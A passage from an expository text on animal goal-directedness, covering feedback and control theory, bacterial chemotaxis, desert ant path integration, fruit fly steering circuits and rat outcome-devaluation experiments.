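A defender of the account can stipulate that no obstacle interferes. Tugby replies that nobody could list every possible obstacle. If an obstacle is defined as whatever would stop the cat from catching the mouse, the account reduces to the claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it. That is true of any cat, and also of inanimate objects such as bricks.

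Systems theories also count too many things as goal-directed. Nagel required that independent variables govern the system, which was meant to exclude the marble in the bowl. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* objects that a pendulum hung from a rubber band can meet this requirement. The band's length changes with the temperature, so gravity and temperature vary independently, but the pendulum is no more goal-directed than an ordinary one. Requiring two independent forces that restore the system to its goal doesn't solve the problem either, because a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it is restored by both gravity and magnetism. Requiring that the two forces also be coordinated would wrongly exclude the body's regulation of water in the blood, since the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, but each responds only to the state of the blood.

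Bedau traces the problem to the attempt to define goal-directedness without reference to value. Appealing to value may be the right way to distinguish a kidney from a pendulum, but it does not identify the cat's goal, because catching a mouse and drinking cream might both be good for a cat. Tugby treats goal-directedness as a real property of certain systems. This property explains what they would do, and no list of conditionals can replace it. Even if he is right, there should be some physical difference between a cat that is waiting for a mouse and one that is waiting for cream.

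The cat may instead contain a representation of its goal, which determines what the goal is whether or not the cat ever attains it. Tugby mentions this possibility in a note and objects that simple goal-directed systems can hardly contain representations. The objection counts against a single theory for cats, torpedoes and thermostats, but representations could still determine the goals of cats alone.

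Conditionals can still be useful evidence despite these counterexamples. Putting down a bowl of cream or letting out a mouse is a sensible way to find out what a cat wants, but the result doesn't constitute the cat's wanting the cream or the mouse.

### Reference values from past perceptions

William Powers, a physicist and electrical engineer who turned to psychology in the 1950s, developed a theory of what the cat might contain. He said that earlier arguments about inner purposes, including the 1943 paper and some of his own work, were all qualitative and had not settled the issue.

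Cziko, in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, explains Powers's first correction to Wiener. In Wiener's diagram of a feedback system, the reference value arrives from outside as an input. This suits a machine such as a car's cruise control, because the driver can press a button to change the speed it maintains. Nobody can set the driver's own target speed this way. He may slow down when he sees a speed limit sign, or speed up to annoy his passenger. Powers concluded that an organism's reference values come from within it.

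He arranged control systems in a hierarchy, in which the output of a higher system sets the reference value of a lower one. Cziko's example is a Mr Smith who walks to the corner shop to get a newspaper. He wants the newspaper to check share prices, and he checks share prices because he is trying to become rich. Each aim sets the reference value for the one below it, and his muscles carry out the walk.

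The hierarchy does not explain what form the reference values take or how an animal acquires them. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), Powers proposed that they are recordings of past perceptions. A higher system selects a recording, and the lower system acts until its present perception matches that recording. Cruise control is a simple example. When the driver reaches 65 miles an hour and presses the "set" button, the machine stores the speedometer's current signal. On a hill ten minutes later, it compares the present speed with that stored reading.

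This proposal handles the empty mousehole well. The cat compares its perception of the present scene with a stored perception of catching a mouse. Both perceptions are inside the cat, so the comparison needs no signal from a living mouse. The proposal also distinguishes the mouse from the cream, because the goal is whichever recording the cat is using as its reference value.

An observer can't see the recording, so Powers suggested a test. If a system is controlling some variable, it will resist disturbances to that variable and ignore disturbances to anything else. If Mr Smith is out for exercise, he should refuse a lift. If he is after a newspaper, he should turn round when he hears that the corner shop has sold out and there is a vending machine the other way. The test has the same complications as the counterfactual account, since a man who wants exercise may accept a lift because it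 has begun to rain. A wrong answer would refute a definition, but the test is only a way of gathering evidence, so it can still be useful if it is occasionally wrong.

The test shows which value a system is maintaining but not where that value came from, so the proposal that all reference values are recordings goes beyond the evidence. Powers in effect proposed that all pursuit works as Plato thought thirst did, and he faces the same difficulty with newborn babies, since a baby has no recording of feeding before its first feed. Powers allowed that the body's most basic settings are inherited, but that means some reference values are not past perceptions. A cook who wants a soup she has never tasted is less of a problem, because she could assemble it from recordings of other soups. The proposal is most plausible for targets that an animal has met before and can no longer sense.

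### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

Powers gave memory the task of supplying the reference value. In *E. coli* it has a different task.

The cell is about two micrometres long and swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When the motors at their bases turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a *run* of about a second. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell *tumbles* on the spot for about a tenth of a second before setting off in a new, largely random direction. The cell cannot turn toward food, so it can only prolong a run that happens to be going the right way.

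To do this, the bacterium needs some sign that conditions are improving. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that bacteria get this sign by comparing conditions over time. They abruptly mixed *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, into a solution with more or less of an attractant, a chemical the cells normally swim toward. After mixing, the concentration was the same everywhere, so there was no gradient to detect. Yet the cells swam smoothly after a sudden rise in concentration, as if they were climbing a gradient, and tumbled after a sudden fall. They could have detected the change only through some trace of the earlier concentration.

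Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal Comparisons in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, measured how far back the comparison reaches. They attached *E. coli* cells to glass by a single flagellum, so that the motor spun the whole body and a microscope revealed which way it was turning. When they released a very brief pulse of attractant beside a cell, counterclockwise rotation became more likely for about a second. For the next three seconds or so it was less likely than usual, and then it returned to normal. They concluded that the cell gives positive weight to the past second and negative weight to the three seconds before that, and responds to the difference. The two weights balance, so a steady concentration has no effect. Simplified to plain averages, the comparison is

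*d* = (average over the last second) − (average over the three seconds before it)

Suppose a cell has spent three seconds at a concentration of 100 units. It tumbles, happens to point up the gradient, and swims for a second while the concentration rises steadily to 102. The average over that second is 101, so *d* = 101 − 100 = 1. A tumble becomes less likely and the run continues. If the cell had pointed down the gradient, the concentration would have fallen to 98, *d* would have been 99 − 100 = −1, and the run would have ended at about the usual time. Howard Berg and Douglas Brown saw this asymmetry in 1972 when they tracked free-swimming cells in shallow gradients and found that runs up the gradient were longer than usual, but runs down it were not noticeably shorter.

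A small difference in the length of runs is enough for the cell to climb. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds on average when it heads upward and 1 second when it heads downward. Ignoring sideways runs and tumbling time, it gains an average of 30 micrometres on each upward run and loses 20 on each downward one. It therefore climbs 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds, or 4 micrometres a second, although it picks its directions at random.

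### A record that is not a target

The cell keeps its record of the past in its receptors, the proteins in its membrane that bind the attractant. The receptors control an enzyme that causes the motors to switch to clockwise rotation, which makes the cell tumble. When attractant binds, the enzyme's activity drops almost at once and tumbles become rarer. More slowly, a second enzyme attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which raises the activity until the cell tumbles at its usual rate again. If the attractant concentration falls, the activity rises, and a third enzyme removes methyl groups until the activity returns to its usual level.

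Biologists call this return to the usual rate *adaptation*. Because methylation lags behind the concentration outside, the number of methyl groups reflects the concentration a little while ago, whereas binding reflects the current concentration. Mutants that cannot add and remove methyl groups, and so cannot keep this record, still respond to attractant, but they do not adapt properly and climb gradients poorly.

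The bacterium's record counts as memory in the broad sense, though it may last only seconds. Suppose two cells are side by side at a concentration of 100, and one has just come from 90 and the other from 110. The first keeps running and the second soon tumbles, even though their surroundings are identical. Gosling compares Plato's thirsty baby before and after his first drink in the same way, but the baby's memory is supposed to supply the object of his desire. The bacterium's memory supplies only a baseline for detecting whether conditions are improving. So if two creatures in the same present condition behave differently because of their pasts, they have memory, but they don't necessarily remember a target.

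The cell subtracts the remembered concentration from the present one, but the remembered concentration is not a reference value, because a system with a reference value acts to reduce the difference. A cell that has risen from 100 units to 101 keeps going; if 100 were its reference value, it would go back. The cell doesn't store a higher concentration as a target either. Once it has adapted to 200 units, it tumbles at about the same rate as it did at 100. Its one reference value is the level of enzyme activity that methylation restores, an inherited setting that specifies nothing about food.

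*E. coli* also swims toward chemically altered sugars and amino acids that it cannot use as nourishment, so "food" may not be the right description of what it pursues. As with the plankton, the target differs from the benefit. When cells gather around a useless chemical, it is the same kind of error as when a torpedo hits a noisemaker.

Removing the attractant shows how this memory differs from a stored target. The cell tumbles more for a time, adapts, and goes back to wandering. It does not search for the place where the attractant was, or keep trying until it regains the lost concentration. The torpedo, which had no memory at all, also loses its target when the target's engines stop. An ant that has lost its nest, by contrast, will search where the nest should be.

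Feedback can therefore work without memory as long as a signal from the target keeps arriving, and memory can improve the pursuit without specifying what the agent pursues. To show that an animal has a remembered target, we must show that it retains something specific to the target and keeps using it after the signals stop. Course correction isn't enough evidence, even when the animal's past affects how it corrects.

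## How desert ants and fruit flies steer by a stored direction

A desert ant that has found food runs straight back to a nest it cannot see. If someone moves the ant first, it runs just as straight to a place where there is no nest. The ant steers by something it retained from the outward trip, which neither the torpedo nor the bacterium could do. Fruit flies can do something simpler and keep to a remembered direction. Researchers have found cells in the fly's brain that signal this direction and cells that compare it with the direction the fly is facing.

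### The ant's running sum

*Cataglyphis fortis* lives on the salt pans of Tunisia, where it forages alone for insects and other small animals killed by the heat. According to *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*, a single trip can cover more than a kilometre and last more than an hour. The outward path twists, but once the ant has food it heads directly for the nest, whose entrance is often a tiny hole in the ground.

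The ant does this by *path integration*, which means keeping a running sum of its own movements. Each stretch of walking has a direction and a length. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the stretches, their sum *P* is the ant's position relative to the nest, and the home vector is the negative of that sum:

*P* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ

home vector = −*P*

If an ant walks 30 m east and then 40 m north before finding a dead fly, *P* is (30, 40), in metres east and metres north. The home vector is therefore (−30, −40), or 30 m west and 40 m south. Its length is √(30² + 40²) = 50 m, and its bearing is about 217° clockwise from north, roughly south-west. The ant has never walked this line, so it cannot be retracing its steps or repeating a practised series of turns. It keeps updating *P* as it runs home, so after 20 m the home vector is 30 m long with the same bearing, and at the nest it is zero.

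For each stretch, the ant needs a direction and a distance. The review *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* lists light from the sky, the earth's magnetic field and the wind as sources of direction. The ant measures distance using its strides and the flow of the scene past its eyes. Wittlinger and colleagues showed that strides matter by altering the legs of ants at a feeder. On the way home, ants on stilts ran too far and ants with shortened legs stopped too soon, because they had measured the outward trip in strides of normal length. But counting strides would mislead an ant that had crossed hills, since climbing adds strides without taking it much further from home. *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* reports that path integration stays accurate over hills, so the ant must somehow correct for slope.

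*A simple mathematical model using centred loops and random perturbations* explains that small errors in the sum build up over a long trip. An ant may therefore reach the end of its vector without finding the nest entrance. It then runs in widening loops, returning repeatedly to where its sum puts the nest. Ants search more widely after longer trips, when the sum is less reliable.

### Moving the animal

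An ant that runs straight home might still be sensing the nest, which gives off an odour and may have a visible hill. For the experiments in *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, researchers flattened the hill and placed a feeder 12 m from the nest, at right angles to the wind. Moving the ant is a more decisive precaution, because its home vector and any signal from the nest then lead to different places.

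Suppose someone picks up the ant in the example at the dead fly and sets it down 20 m further east, so that it is now 50 m east and 40 m north of the nest. Because the ant took no steps while being carried, its running sum has not changed. It therefore runs to a point 30 m west and 40 m south of where it was set down, and searches there, 20 m east of the nest. An ant homing on a signal from the nest would instead run 64 m on a bearing of about 231°.

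Rüdiger Wehner and Mandyam Srinivasan did the classic study of these searches in two species of *Cataglyphis*. *Ants’ navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience* recounts that each ant centred its search on the point where its vector run ended.

*A dung beetle that path integrates without the use of landmarks* measures the same effect in *Scarabaeus galenus*. The beetles collected dung pellets from a feeder 125 cm from their burrow. When a beetle came for its seventh pellet, the researchers moved it and the feeder 50 cm to the left, to the right, toward the burrow or away from it. The beetle set off parallel to its old homeward path and then began to search. If the beetles had detected the burrow, moving them would not have shifted their searches, and if they had relied entirely on their running sums, each centimetre of displacement would have shifted the search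 by a centimetre. In 27 beetles, the search shifted by 0.94 cm per centimetre for sideways moves, so a beetle moved 50 cm sideways searched about 47 cm to the side of its burrow. The shift was 0.87 cm per centimetre for moves along the line to the burrow.

Experimenters can also keep the surroundings the same and change the vector. *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing* compares ants caught at the feeder, with the whole trip home still ahead of them, with ants caught just before they entered the nest, when their vectors were close to zero. The researchers released both groups in the same unfamiliar area 50 m away. Both groups were on their way home and faced the same scene, so a consistent difference in the direction they set off would have to come from their vectors.

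An ant with a home vector does not always follow it. In *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment*, some ants still had home vectors that ended 4 or 8 m away, but unlike Wehner and Srinivasan's ants, they did not drift in that direction as they searched. They kept returning to the place where they had started searching. Perhaps a second vector cancelled part of the first, or the ants had reset the sum to zero.

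In *Cataglyphis* and the dung beetle, however, the evidence for a stored target is strong. The home vector is specific to the nest, persists without any signal from it, and determines where the animal searches. It works even when the nest is missing, a case that the 1943 definition of purpose had difficulty with. It is an odd sort of stored target, though, because in feedback terms the running sum is an estimate of the current state, and the reference value is zero for every ant on every trip. The ant needs to acquire only that estimate, which is enough to get it home but wouldn't take it back to a good feeding site.

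### A compass and a goal in the fly's brain

To use a stored direction, an animal must compare it with the direction it is facing. Researchers know most about this comparison in the fruit fly *Drosophila*, where it takes place in the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain.

In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied three kinds of cell there. They held flies in place above a ball floating on air, facing a screen that showed a vertical blue bar. When a fly turned on the ball, the bar moved across the screen the way the sun would move across the fly's view. Hungry, warm flies in this setup often walk straight for hundreds of body lengths, at an angle to the bar that differs from fly to fly and seems arbitrary.

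The *EPG* neurons signal the fly's heading. They lie around a ring-shaped structure, and a patch of activity, which biologists call a bump, travels round the ring as the fly turns. The *FC2* neurons signal the goal direction by the position of a bump in another structure, the fan-shaped body. Both signals are relative to the outside world, as a compass bearing is, but to steer, the fly has to turn left or right. The *PFL3* neurons receive both signals and make the conversion. (The names are abbreviations for the parts of the brain where the cells have their branches.)

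There are 24 PFL3 neurons. In the model of the circuit, they form twelve pairs, each with one cell that promotes left turns and one that promotes right turns. A cell's firing rate *r* is

*r* = *f*(cos(*H* − *H*ₚ) + 0.63 cos(*G* − *G*ₚ))

*H* is the fly's heading and *G* its goal direction. *H*ₚ and *G*ₚ are the heading and goal at which this particular cell fires most, and 0.63 is the weight of the goal signal relative to the heading signal. The function *f* converts the sum into spikes per second:

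*f*(*x*) = 29.23 ln(1 + exp(2.17(*x* − 0.7)))

It stays near zero when *x* is well below zero and climbs steeply as *x* increases.

Suppose the goal is north-east, at 45°, and the fly is facing north, at 0°. In one pair of cells, *G*ₚ is 45°, so the goal term is 0.63 × cos 0° = 0.63 for both. The right-turning cell has *H*ₚ = −22.5° and the left-turning cell has *H*ₚ = 112.5°. Their firing rates are

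right: *f*(cos 22.5° + 0.63) = *f*(1.55) ≈ 58 spikes per second

left: *f*(cos 112.5° + 0.63) = *f*(0.25) ≈ 9 spikes per second

The fly turns right. When it reaches 45°, its heading is 67.5° from the *H*ₚ of each cell, so both fire at about 32 spikes per second and the turn ends. If it overshoots to 90°, the rates reverse and the fly turns back left.

The other pairs are also active, and some favour the wrong turn. In the pair with *G*ₚ at −135°, directly opposite the goal, the left-turning cell fires faster than its partner. But the goal term for this pair is −0.63, so the two cells fire at only about 3.5 and 0.2 spikes per second. They therefore have little effect on the fly's turn, which depends on the difference between the totals for all the right-turning and all the left-turning cells. In the model, that difference reaches zero almost exactly at the goal, whichever direction the goal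 is in. It is also zero when the fly faces directly away from the goal, but there the slightest turn leads to a further turn the same way, so the fly does not settle on that heading.

*A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (Mitchell and Webb, 2026) explains why this works. Activity in a goal neuron selects a left-turning cell and a right-turning cell, and the fly rotates until the two are in balance. The goal neuron therefore signals the direction midway between the headings at which those two cells fire most, here (−22.5 + 112.5) ÷ 2 = 45°. Mitchell and Webb also simulated a deliberately irregular circuit, with four compass cells, three goal cells and unequal numbers of left-turning and right-turning cells, and it could still steer. A cell's activity specifies north-east because of how the cell connects to the rest of the circuit, whether or not one calls that activity a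 representation.

Like the fly, the torpedo steers by the difference between a left and a right signal. Both of the torpedo's signals come from the ship, but one of the two inputs the fly compares is a goal signal, which need not come from anything the fly is sensing.

### Separating the goal from the heading

When a fly walks straight toward its goal, its heading and goal direction are the same, so the position of either bump could represent either one. To separate them, Mussells Pires and colleagues suddenly moved the bar 90° around the screen and held it still for two seconds. The fly had not moved, but to the fly it looked as if it had turned 90°. On average, the EPG bump moved about 90° with the apparent heading, while the FC2 bump stayed where it was. Once the fly regained control of the bar, it typically turned back to its earlier heading.

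The main result for FC2 comes from only 17 jumps in seven flies. The researchers used strict criteria to be confident that a fly's goal had not changed, including that it must return to within 30° of its earlier heading. Together, the criteria excluded 93 per cent of all jumps. That is a worrying amount of data to leave out, but the results were much the same with looser criteria that kept 59 per cent of the jumps.

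The researchers then moved the goal signal by using a laser to activate FC2 neurons at one of two sites, about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. The full width corresponds to 360°, so the two sites should produce headings about 180° apart. As the laser switched between sites, flies tended to switch between two headings, which differed by 166° on average. Control flies, whose FC2 neurons did not respond to the laser, showed no such pattern.

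Aiming the laser at the same site led to different headings in different flies, as expected, because each fly's compass has its own offset from the outside world. A fly could reach its new heading from different starting positions, so the laser was not forcing a particular movement. In effect, the experimenters changed the reference heading, and the fly's own feedback system steered toward it. When they instead activated PFL3 neurons on one side of the brain, flies turned toward that side on 92 per cent of trials.

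These flies had taken up some direction and kept to it, so none of this shows where a fly's goal comes from. In another experiment, the researchers gave flies a direction to remember. Air blew for 30 seconds from a fixed direction relative to the bar, and the flies walked upwind. The researchers then switched off the air and suddenly moved the bar by 180°, so a fly that just kept walking would face the wrong way. Flies typically turned back to the direction the wind had come from. They did so more accurately after repeated exposure to the same wind, and some could do it for all six wind directions tested.

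Flies with their EPG neurons blocked, and so without a working compass, still turned into the wind while it blew, but they did not return to that direction after the wind stopped. They apparently needed the compass to learn the direction or to use it once the wind had gone. Blocking about ten of the 24 PFL3 neurons had a milder effect. These flies could hold roughly one fewer of the six directions than controls, which is about what the model predicts when some pairs are incomplete.

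### Returning to an odour that has gone

Tracking a food odour on the wind is a more natural reason for a fly to remember a direction. Many researchers have thought insects do this mainly by reflex, surging upwind when they smell the odour and casting from side to side when they lose it. Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, tested whether flies also use memory.

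The flies walked on a ball in complete darkness. A nozzle swung around each fly so that the wind always seemed to come from the same direction. When a fly's path entered an invisible corridor, usually 50 mm wide and a metre long, the researchers added the smell of apple cider vinegar to the air. The flies followed one edge of the corridor, spending about five seconds at a time inside before turning out into clean air and coming back.

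Some of these excursions lasted tens of seconds and took the fly hundreds of millimetres away. The fly could still feel the wind, but nothing it sensed indicated which side the corridor was on. Yet it came back by a shorter and straighter path than it had taken out. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers simulated journeys by joining the real flies' runs and turns in random order. The simulated flies often found the corridor again, but by much longer routes that were no more direct than their routes out. Real flies could also follow a corridor at right angles to the wind, although returning to it meant walking downwind, against their usual tendency.

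After flies had spent ten minutes tracking an odour corridor slanted at 45° to the wind, the researchers removed the odour while the flies were outside the corridor. The flies set off in the direction that had previously brought them back to it, and kept going that way even when they were hundreds of millimetres from where they had last met the odour.

An ant stops running and starts searching at the end of its home vector, but the fly's memory seems to include no distance at which to stop. The flies also did not circle the place where they last smelled vinegar, as flies do when they have lost a drop of sugar. In another test, the researchers moved the corridor 20 mm away each time a fly left it, and the flies kept going until they reached it. This suggests that they stored the direction to the edge but not its distance or position. That would suit a real plume, which can shift while the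 fly is outside it.

Siliciano and colleagues propose that a fly updates this memory each time it re-enters the odour, using the direction in which it is travelling at that moment. With the values they fitted for an average fly, and leaving out random variation, the rule is

new memory = 0.727 × old memory + 0.437 × entry direction

Both memories are vectors, and the entry direction is a vector of length 1. The memory for entries starts at zero in a fly with no memory of the plume. Its length is 0.437 after one entry, 0.755 after a second in the same direction and 0.986 after a third, and it approaches 1.60 after many more. If the fly then starts entering from the opposite direction, the values are 0.73, 0.09 and −0.37, so the third such entry reverses the memory. Simulated flies tracked all the corridors less well when the researchers removed their memory for entries.

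Real flies changed direction even faster than the rule predicts. Those that had followed a corridor slanting one way rarely managed to follow a second segment slanting the other way. The researchers gave some of them one training session, in which vinegar arrived when the fly happened to walk in the direction it would need for the second segment. This single session improved their tracking of that segment, whereas training in the old direction made no difference. In a further test, when flies received the same sequence of odour pulses as before regardless of where they walked, their learned bias soon faded. Maintaining the memory evidently required a consistent relation between the odour and the fly's direction.

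Silencing the EPG neurons while the corridor kept moving away made flies wander off upwind and return successfully less often. Silencing the FC2 neurons also impaired tracking. The researchers recorded both kinds of neuron at once in six flies. The EPG and FC2 bumps mostly coincided while a fly walked upwind before meeting any odour. During tracking, the FC2 bump followed the fly's heading inside the odour and as the fly first left it. The bump then moved toward the direction of the plume's edge, several seconds before the fly turned that way.

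### Is the goal signal only a record of heading?

A sceptic could say that the FC2 bump tracked a fly's average heading over the last minute, rather than its goal. In the 2024 recordings, a fly's "goal" was its average heading over a long, straight walk, or its heading just before the bar jumped. A one-minute average would barely change during a two-second jump, so it would stay still just as a goal signal should.

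Two findings in the same study count against this. The FC2 bump can move too quickly at other times to be a slow average, and activating FC2 neurons changes the fly's course, which would not happen if they only recorded its heading. But the fly might also steer by a record of its past heading, just as cruise control maintains a speed it has recorded. A fly that had settled on an arbitrary angle could likewise have stored its heading and used it as the reference value. The sceptic would then be right that the signal originated as a record of past heading, but the signal would also be the fly's goal.

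The plume recordings are more convincing because the bump of activity in FC2 neurons turned toward the plume's edge while the fly was still heading elsewhere. Siliciano and colleagues chose where the edge was, so they did not need to infer its direction from the fly's behaviour. The number of flies was small, but the result is difficult to explain if FC2 neurons only average the fly's recent headings.

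Experiments on monarch butterflies support the same conclusion. Beetz, Kraus and el Jundi (2023), in *Neural representation of goal direction in the monarch butterfly brain*, recorded from the central complex of tethered butterflies flying at a fixed angle to a virtual sun. When the sun moved, the butterflies changed course to keep the same angle to it. The researchers then gave 17 butterflies small electric shocks whenever they flew roughly in their chosen direction, until they adopted a new one, which differed from the old by about 130° on average. Of 65 neurons, 20 changed their preferred direction after the shocks but not when the sun moved. Another 13 changed theirs when the sun moved but not after the shocks, as compass cells should.

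Beetz and colleagues still had to infer the butterfly's goal from its average heading, but they describe one cell whose tuning began to change before the butterfly changed direction. If other cells do the same, the signal could be helping to cause the new course rather than only recording past headings.

### Where the direction persists between uses

Even if FC2 activity signals the goal, the lasting memory may be stored elsewhere. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw the FC2 bump drift while the fly's goal, judged over a longer period, seemed unchanged. They suggest that the memory could be stored in the strengths of connections onto the FC2 neurons, or in a molecular change within those neurons that their recordings would not show.

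In the plume experiments, a fly's FC2 bump follows its heading while the fly is inside the odour, so the bump no longer holds the direction back to the edge. A few seconds after the fly leaves, the bump points to the edge again. Something other than the bump must have preserved that direction in the meantime.

Siliciano and colleagues propose that the fly's entry direction is stored in plastic synapses, which are connections whose strength changes with experience. These synapses would belong to *tangential* neurons, each of which connects to cells across the full width of the fan-shaped body. Some tangential neurons respond to odour. If one became active as the fly crossed the edge, its connections could change by different amounts at different positions, depending on the fly's direction of travel. Later activity in that neuron could recreate a bump of activity at the corresponding position,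 restoring the fly's entry direction as its goal.

The signals that the proposal requires come together in the fan-shaped body. Matheson, Lanz and colleagues (2022), in *A neural circuit for wind-guided olfactory navigation*, found tangential neurons that responded to odour whatever the wind direction. Both these neurons and others that signal wind direction connect to *h∆C* neurons in this region. When the researchers activated a few scattered h∆C neurons, a fly walked in a direction that was repeatable for that fly. This shows that activity in these neurons can set a direction. The proposal also requires experience to change the synapses, which is still a hypothesis.

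An earlier model of path integration stored the running sum in activity circulating between connected neurons. Chilling an ant until it is unconscious should stop this activity and erase the whole sum. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* (Goulard, Heinze and Webb, 2023) cites experiments in which chilled ants and dung beetles lost their memory of distance but not of direction, and notes that bumblebees showed no effect over shorter distances. This indirect evidence makes it unlikely that circulating activity alone holds the entire home vector, and distance and direction may be stored in different ways.

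### From a heading to a place

A remembered heading can lead a fly back to a long edge, but it is much less useful for finding one particular feeder. In the earlier example, the dead fly lay 30 m east and 40 m north of the nest, so an ant starting from the nest would reach it on a bearing of about 37°. An ant that had wandered to a point 10 m east and 60 m north of the nest would have to go south-east, and keeping to 37° would take it further away.

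Path integration can solve this problem if the ant also stores a position. Goulard and colleagues build on an earlier model of *vector memory*, in which an insect that finds food stores the running sum it has at that moment. It can reload this stored sum later and subtract its current position:

vector to the food = *F* − *P*

*F* is the stored position of the food and *P* is the ant's present position. For the ant that has wandered off, this gives (30, 40) − (10, 60) = (20, −20), or about 28 m to the south-east. *F* stays the same wherever the ant goes, but the direction it should walk in changes as it moves. If *F* is zero, the formula gives −*P*, the home vector. Going home is therefore a special case in which the ant doesn't have to learn the reference value *F*, as it does to return to food.

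The same arithmetic would explain how an animal could take a shortcut. Suppose a bee has found a second feeder 20 m west and 40 m north of its hive. The vector from the first feeder to the second is (−20, 40) − (30, 40) = (−50, 0), or 50 m due west, so the bee could fly directly between them without having flown that route before. Modellers introduced vector memories partly because bees appear to take new shortcuts between food sources and to develop efficient routes around several feeders.

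Goulard and colleagues suggest that stored positions would also help insects that have no nest. An insect following a faint or intermittent signal could store its position and heading whenever it was clearly on course. When the signal faded, it could use both to work out a place to aim for, even though it had never stored the target's location. In their simulations, this strategy helped the model insect reach a target in cluttered surroundings and follow a familiar route.

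Flies may also use positions, though they seem to store only a direction when tracking a plume. Goulard and colleagues cite evidence that an artificial food reward makes a fly reset its running sum to zero at the place where it received the reward. This would let the fly return to the food as an ant returns to its nest, and it fits how flies search around a lost drop of sugar.

The evidence for these models is much weaker than the evidence for the steering circuit. Goulard and colleagues locate the running sum in the *h∆* neurons of the fan-shaped body, the larger family to which the h∆C cells belong, but they acknowledge that nobody has direct evidence for this. Mussells Pires and colleagues speculate that the FC2 and PFL3 neurons also steer insects toward places. On that view, other cells would compute the vector to the place and update its direction as the insect moved, and the steering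 circuit would use only the direction. Their experiments tested which way a fly should walk but not how far, so it is still unknown whether the fly's goal signal can follow the changing direction of a fixed place.

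## Whether a rat presses a lever because it remembers the food

A hungry rat in a small chamber presses a lever, and a food pellet drops into a tray. After a few sessions the rat presses steadily. The pressing alone is poor evidence that the rat wants food and knows how to get it, because the sight of the lever may be enough to trigger the press.

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists disagreed about whether a rat presses a lever because it remembers the food. Edward Thorndike's *law of effect* (1911) held that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and whatever the animal has just done in it. On this view, the rat has memory in the broad sense that training has changed it lastingly, but the change is only a tendency to press when it sees the lever and includes no information about food. Edward Tolman argued instead that the rat expects the food. According to *Behavioural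 and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006), the dispute made little progress until psychologists had a behavioural test that could distinguish the two accounts.

To test whether a rat presses a lever because it remembers the food, experimenters can change how much the rat values the food and see whether the pressing changes too. They can find out where an ant is heading by moving it, but that wouldn't help with the rat, which isn't heading anywhere.

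### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson reported such an experiment in 1981. The method, *outcome devaluation*, lowers the value of a reward after training and asks whether the animal then works less for it. As Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) recount in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, it went like this:

1. **Training.** Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
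2. **Devaluation.** Away from the lever, the rats ate pellets and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings they ate fewer pellets. Control rats had the pellets and the illness too, but at separate times, so they formed no aversion.
3. **Test.** The rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing.

The rats with the aversion pressed significantly less than the controls. The law of effect predicts that the two groups will press equally, because the pellets strengthened the connection between the lever and the press during training, and an illness that the rat suffered without touching the lever should not weaken it. To press less, the rats had to combine two things they had learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. Pressing seldom stops altogether in these tests, so some of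 it may still be automatic.

The illness could have put the rats off the whole chamber, so Adams and Dickinson also gave them a second food, which arrived whatever they did. Rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Robert Rescorla later used a tighter design, in which each rat pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. When he made one of the foods disgusting, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it. Both actions took place in the same chamber, so a dislike of the chamber could not explain the difference.

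Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill of it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. They had 45 minutes to drink that flavour before one test and a different flavour before another. They drank similar amounts on both days. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned by pressing, so the difference was not just due to reduced hunger.

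### Why the food must stay away

The test has to omit the food, because otherwise even a rat with no memory of it would slow down. Such a rat would press automatically, taste a pellet that now disgusted it, and press less because the pellet had directly punished the press.

Adams had already encountered this problem in 1980. He trained rats for five days, then gave some of them an aversion to the pellets. The aversion made no difference to how much they pressed while the lever delivered nothing. When the lever delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the controls. If he had run only the second test, he would have concluded that the rats pressed with an expectation of the pellets, though the first test gave no evidence of one. The second test did confirm that the rats had acquired the aversion.

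A rat may keep pressing the lever even though it remembers that the food is bad. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1, but enhanced by D2, receptor antagonists* describes rats whose lever pressing was unaffected by devaluation of the food in a test without food. But the same rats visited the food tray less often, so they had retained something about the food.

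Balleine and colleagues found a similar difference between two actions in a sequence. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, and in one session rewarded the sequence with sugar water. Half the rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards. The others received it six hours later, which in earlier experiments had been too late to put rats off the sugar water. During the session, the rats later treated immediately performed the two actions 5.8 and 6.9 times a minute, and the others 5.5 and 6.5 times, a difference well within chance. In a test the next day without sugar water, the rats treated immediately performed the second action less often than the others did, but not the first action.

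Balleine and colleagues attribute the drop to a *Pavlovian* process, in which signals that food is near lose their attraction. They think the earlier action depends on incentive learning, a separate process in which the rat learns the food's value by eating it. If they are right, an animal may respond less after devaluation without remembering what its action earns, or keep responding at the same rate even though the action isn't automatic. Rescorla's design handles the first problem better than the second.

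### When the food stops mattering

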